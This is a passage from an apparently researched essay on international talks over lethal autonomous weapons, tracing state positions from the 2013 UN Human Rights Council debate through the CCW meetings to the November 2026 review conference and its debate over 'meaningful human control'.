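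Heyns made a weaker, historical argument in the same passage. He suggested that leaders founded the United Nations partly because they had personally made the central decisions of the world wars, and he linked this to the absence of a global war since. Too many other things could explain that absence, including nuclear weapons.

### How states answered

About two dozen states responded in the council, and Wareham (2013) transcribed their statements in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her commentary is partisan, but readers can check it against the transcripts.

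Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, called for states to consider a ban, not only a moratorium. She argued that when one side risks only money, the result "is no longer war but one-sided killing". She said that experience with drones had shown how hard it is to restrict such weapons once they are in use. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium.

Britain considered existing law sufficient and had no plans to support a ban. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes Britain as the only state to reject a moratorium, but in Wareham's transcript the British delegate, Chris Lomax, mentions a ban and not a moratorium. Alistair Burt did reject a moratorium in the Commons the following month.

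The American delegate, Stephen Townley, praised the Pentagon's directive, as Heyns had done. He said, "Some existing weapon systems meet the basic definition of an autonomous weapon", and named Aegis and Patriot as examples. Less than three weeks later, Burt accepted a very similar definition but told the Commons that nobody had built such a weapon.

France promised that it had no robotic weapons able to fire on their own and did not intend to acquire any, and said that people must keep their role in the decision to open fire. Germany wanted more transparency and proposed that states include unmanned systems in their reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. China thought the discussion was at a very early stage and asked for further study. Russia was surprisingly worried, given its later position. Its delegate said that such machines could significantly undermine the ability of international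 law "to maintain minimal legal order".

Nobody opposed further discussion, but several governments did not want to hold it in the Human Rights Council. The European Union, the United States and Britain preferred a forum that dealt with arms or the law of war. This was reasonable, since the council has little military expertise, but the debate may have given the American and British governments another reason. Iran used it to condemn American drone strikes as existing uses of lethal autonomous robots, although a person fired every missile from those drones. Lomax asked the council to discuss drones and autonomous robots separately.

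### Why the talks moved to the CCW

Brazil and France suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum for discussing autonomous weapons. Members of this 1980 treaty add protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. France argued that the CCW would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military knowledge, and that all the relevant states would be more likely to accept the result. The treaty had 117 parties, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), including the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain, which the campaign considered advanced in developing autonomous weapons.

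The CCW also offered an encouraging precedent: in 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before armies started using them. Pakistan's delegate cited this ban in May 2013, and so did many speakers a year later. But the laser protocol covers only weapons designed specifically to blind people, and this narrow purpose made them fairly easy to define and give up. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, including missile defences that armies already depend on.

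The disadvantage of the CCW was that its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. States had negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW, and Human Rights Watch later named that route as an alternative for autonomous weapons. Governments could have taken it in 2013, but probably without several of the countries most likely to build the weapons, which did take part in the CCW talks.

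The veto mattered little at first because the talks were non-binding. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reports that on 11 November Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who chaired that year's CCW meeting, proposed a three-day discussion. Members extended it to four days and approved it on 15 November, less than six months after Heyns's presentation.

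The mandate was to discuss questions related to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". It did not define these systems or mention a treaty or human control. The word "emerging" allowed states to treat Patriot as outside the subject, and "weapons systems" excluded intelligence software such as SKYNET. Simon-Michel was to write a report "under his own responsibility", which meant that the participants did not have to approve it, as Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) explains. He could record a disagreement without anyone vetoing the text, but his report would not bind the participants.

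### Who adopted the phrase in May 2014

Representatives of 86 governments attended the Geneva meeting of 13 to 16 May 2014, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke about their possible advantages. Five called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

Wareham described "meaningful human control" as the main point of common ground and named ten states that stressed it: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Britain. The table gives the positions of seven governments and the Red Cross, as Wareham recorded them.

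| Participant | Human control | The law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Saw nothing in customary law that would prohibit autonomy in weapons |
| Britain | Committed itself to meaningful human control over all weapons | Thought the unrestricted use of a weapon that could not comply would already be unlawful |
| France | Among the ten supporters | Thought it premature to write a definition |
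| Germany | Among the ten, but asked what the phrase meant | Thought the phrase might guide states without being a legal principle |
| Russia | Not among the ten | Thought it too early for legal definitions, and noted that the law was written for human beings |
| China | Not among the ten | Asked how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not exist |
| Pakistan | Not among the ten; wanted a ban | Called it "highly debatable" to apply existing principles to "a killing machine" |
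| Red Cross (ICRC) | Suggested studying how people control weapons already in service | Asked how anyone could test a weapon whose effects were unpredictable |

The phrase "meaningful human control" was easy to accept because governments had not agreed on what it required. Britain could endorse it without giving up Burt's view that setting a naval gun's parameters was enough control. Norway defined autonomous weapons as ones that search for, identify and attack targets "without any meaningful human control". Few governments would defend a weapon described that way, but the definition does not help decide which weapons it covers.

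The United States preferred other words on principle. Its delegates said that "weapons systems don't make decisions". People set the criteria, and the machine compares what it senses with them. In this view, human judgement enters when engineers design and test a weapon and when a commander chooses to use it, as well as at the moment of attack. The Americans also saw "no clean dividing lines" between degrees of autonomy.

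They also had a practical reason. Matthew Waxman, an invited speaker on the law, warned that meaningful human control could cast doubt on many existing systems. The United States had operated such systems for decades, and its delegate had called them autonomous the year before.

Pakistan's position was at least as consistent, because a standard of human control implies that any weapon meeting it is acceptable, and Pakistan did not want to accept autonomous weapons at all.

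France and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagreed about whether the talks should deal with existing weapons. France wanted to exclude systems that were merely automated or remotely controlled. The ICRC saw no clear line between automated and autonomous weapons, and proposed examining the "critical functions" of weapons that armies already had. This would have given delegates, who were otherwise discussing the control of machines that nobody had seen, some evidence, such as the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns. But it would also have made governments defend weapons they had no intention of giving up, and some might then have blocked the talks.

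The three lawyers on the first legal panel, Waxman, Nils Melzer and Marco Sassòli, thought that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves. Sassòli expected that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants, and said that robots would not commit rape. Heather Roff, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied that rape in war is often state policy. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected that some legal experts disagreed with the panel.

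According to Wareham, Simon-Michel wrote in his report that many delegations thought meaningful human control could be useful for dealing with autonomy. He also listed a ban as one possible way forward.

### The April 2015 meeting

CCW members agreed to meet again from 13 to 17 April 2015, chaired by the German ambassador Michael Biontino. After the opening statements, Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that nearly two-thirds of governments had cited the need for meaningful human control. The phrase had spread quickly in the two years since Article 36 proposed it, but citing it did not commit a government to Article 36's requirements, or even to a treaty. Virtually every government wanted to keep talking, but Human Rights Watch acknowledged that there was no consensus on what to do about the weapons.

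### Learning machines and intelligence software

Delegates in 2014 discussed machines that learn, though mostly in general terms. France said the weapons of concern would use artificial intelligence "with self-learning abilities" and would act unpredictably. The Netherlands called predictability essential. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, told the meeting that machines would not be able to understand complicated, changing situations in the near future. Wareham's notes on the technical sessions record no discussion of training data or the error rates of learned classifiers. These subjects would have been useful because a weapon can use a classifier that stops learning once engineers have trained it, and France's description might not cover such a weapon.

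The same notes do not mention software that helps people decide whom to attack. The public did not learn about SKYNET until three weeks after the 2015 meeting. Sierra Leone had come fairly close to the subject in the Human Rights Council in 2013, when its delegate asked whether using robots to kill terrorism suspects outside a war zone would be an extrajudicial execution. The question did not address how someone had become a suspect.

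The limits of the CCW mandate matter more now that armed forces use such software widely. UN guidance quoted by Jurist, a legal news site, defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, so the definition excludes programs like Maven.

### From guiding principles to a deadline of 2028

In 2016 CCW members replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. By April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) thought almost all members agreed that the talks had to centre on "what constitutes acceptable human control". A year later the Campaign (2019) complained that a small group of states had "limited the ambition of the majority".

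In November 2019, CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles. The principles state that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" and that human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but they do not mention meaningful human control. This wording is much closer to the American position in 2014 than to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. A government could satisfy it mainly through careful design and testing.

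The expert group later worked on a draft text for an instrument, and the 2024 and 2025 versions call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and drops "meaningful". It is a sensible compromise, but "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the Pentagon's directive.

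Governments impatient with the CCW also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind its members. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour and Russia against. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

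Three weeks later, CCW members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. They had two proposals for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028, also leading to a draft protocol. A protocol would legally bind the states that joined it.

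The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a weaker decision. According to Jurist, the experts are to "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and again asked for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had urged states before the conference to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources", and it criticised the mandate they adopted as diluted.

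Unlike the 2013 mandate, this one at least gives the experts a text to write and a deadline. Its effect on human control will depend on the wording they choose and on whether the instrument is binding.

### Why progress has been slow

Campaigners mostly blame the consensus rule and the powers that use it. The events of 2026 support them. The United States and Russia lost a vote 163 to 5 in October, but in November, when consensus was required, they could block a mandate for a treaty. Løvold notes that CCW members have not adopted a new protocol on any weapon since 2003. Members did ban blinding lasers under the same rule, but consensus leads to paralysis when a powerful state wants to keep a weapon or the option of building it.

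The other explanation is that governments really disagree about whether they need new law. Britain said in 2013 that existing law was enough, and Russia argued the same in 2026. The United States has favoured voluntary norms. Most governments at the 2026 conference answered that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Lawyers who don't represent governments also disagree, as Sassòli and Docherty did in 2014. The disagreement is hard to resolve because both sides can accept the same facts. A treaty might add little if a commander already breaks the law by using a poorly understood machine, but it could settle how well the commander must understand the machine if the law leaves that unclear.

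The majority is also less united than the October vote suggests. The resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the 163 that voted for the resolution were not on its list. Some of them may not have made their position clear, but the consensus rule is not the only obstacle to a treaty for those governments.

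The legal argument is hard to separate from military interest, because some of the states that say existing law is enough are among those with the most to lose from new rules. Changes in their positions suggest that interest matters a good deal. In 2013 Russia warned that autonomous weapons could undermine the international legal system, and it now relies on that system to regulate them. The United States supported the Assembly's resolution in 2023 and opposed the one in 2026, although the laws of war had not changed in between.

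The states that want a treaty could have avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating one elsewhere, as they did with landmines. They have been reluctant because a treaty without the United States, Russia or Israel would not bind countries that are developing the weapons. It might still discourage them, as Asaro hoped even an imperfect ban would. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would seriously weaken confidence in the CCW. The conference did not adopt one, but with two more years of talks ahead, the states that want a treaty have put off deciding whether to negotiate elsewhere.
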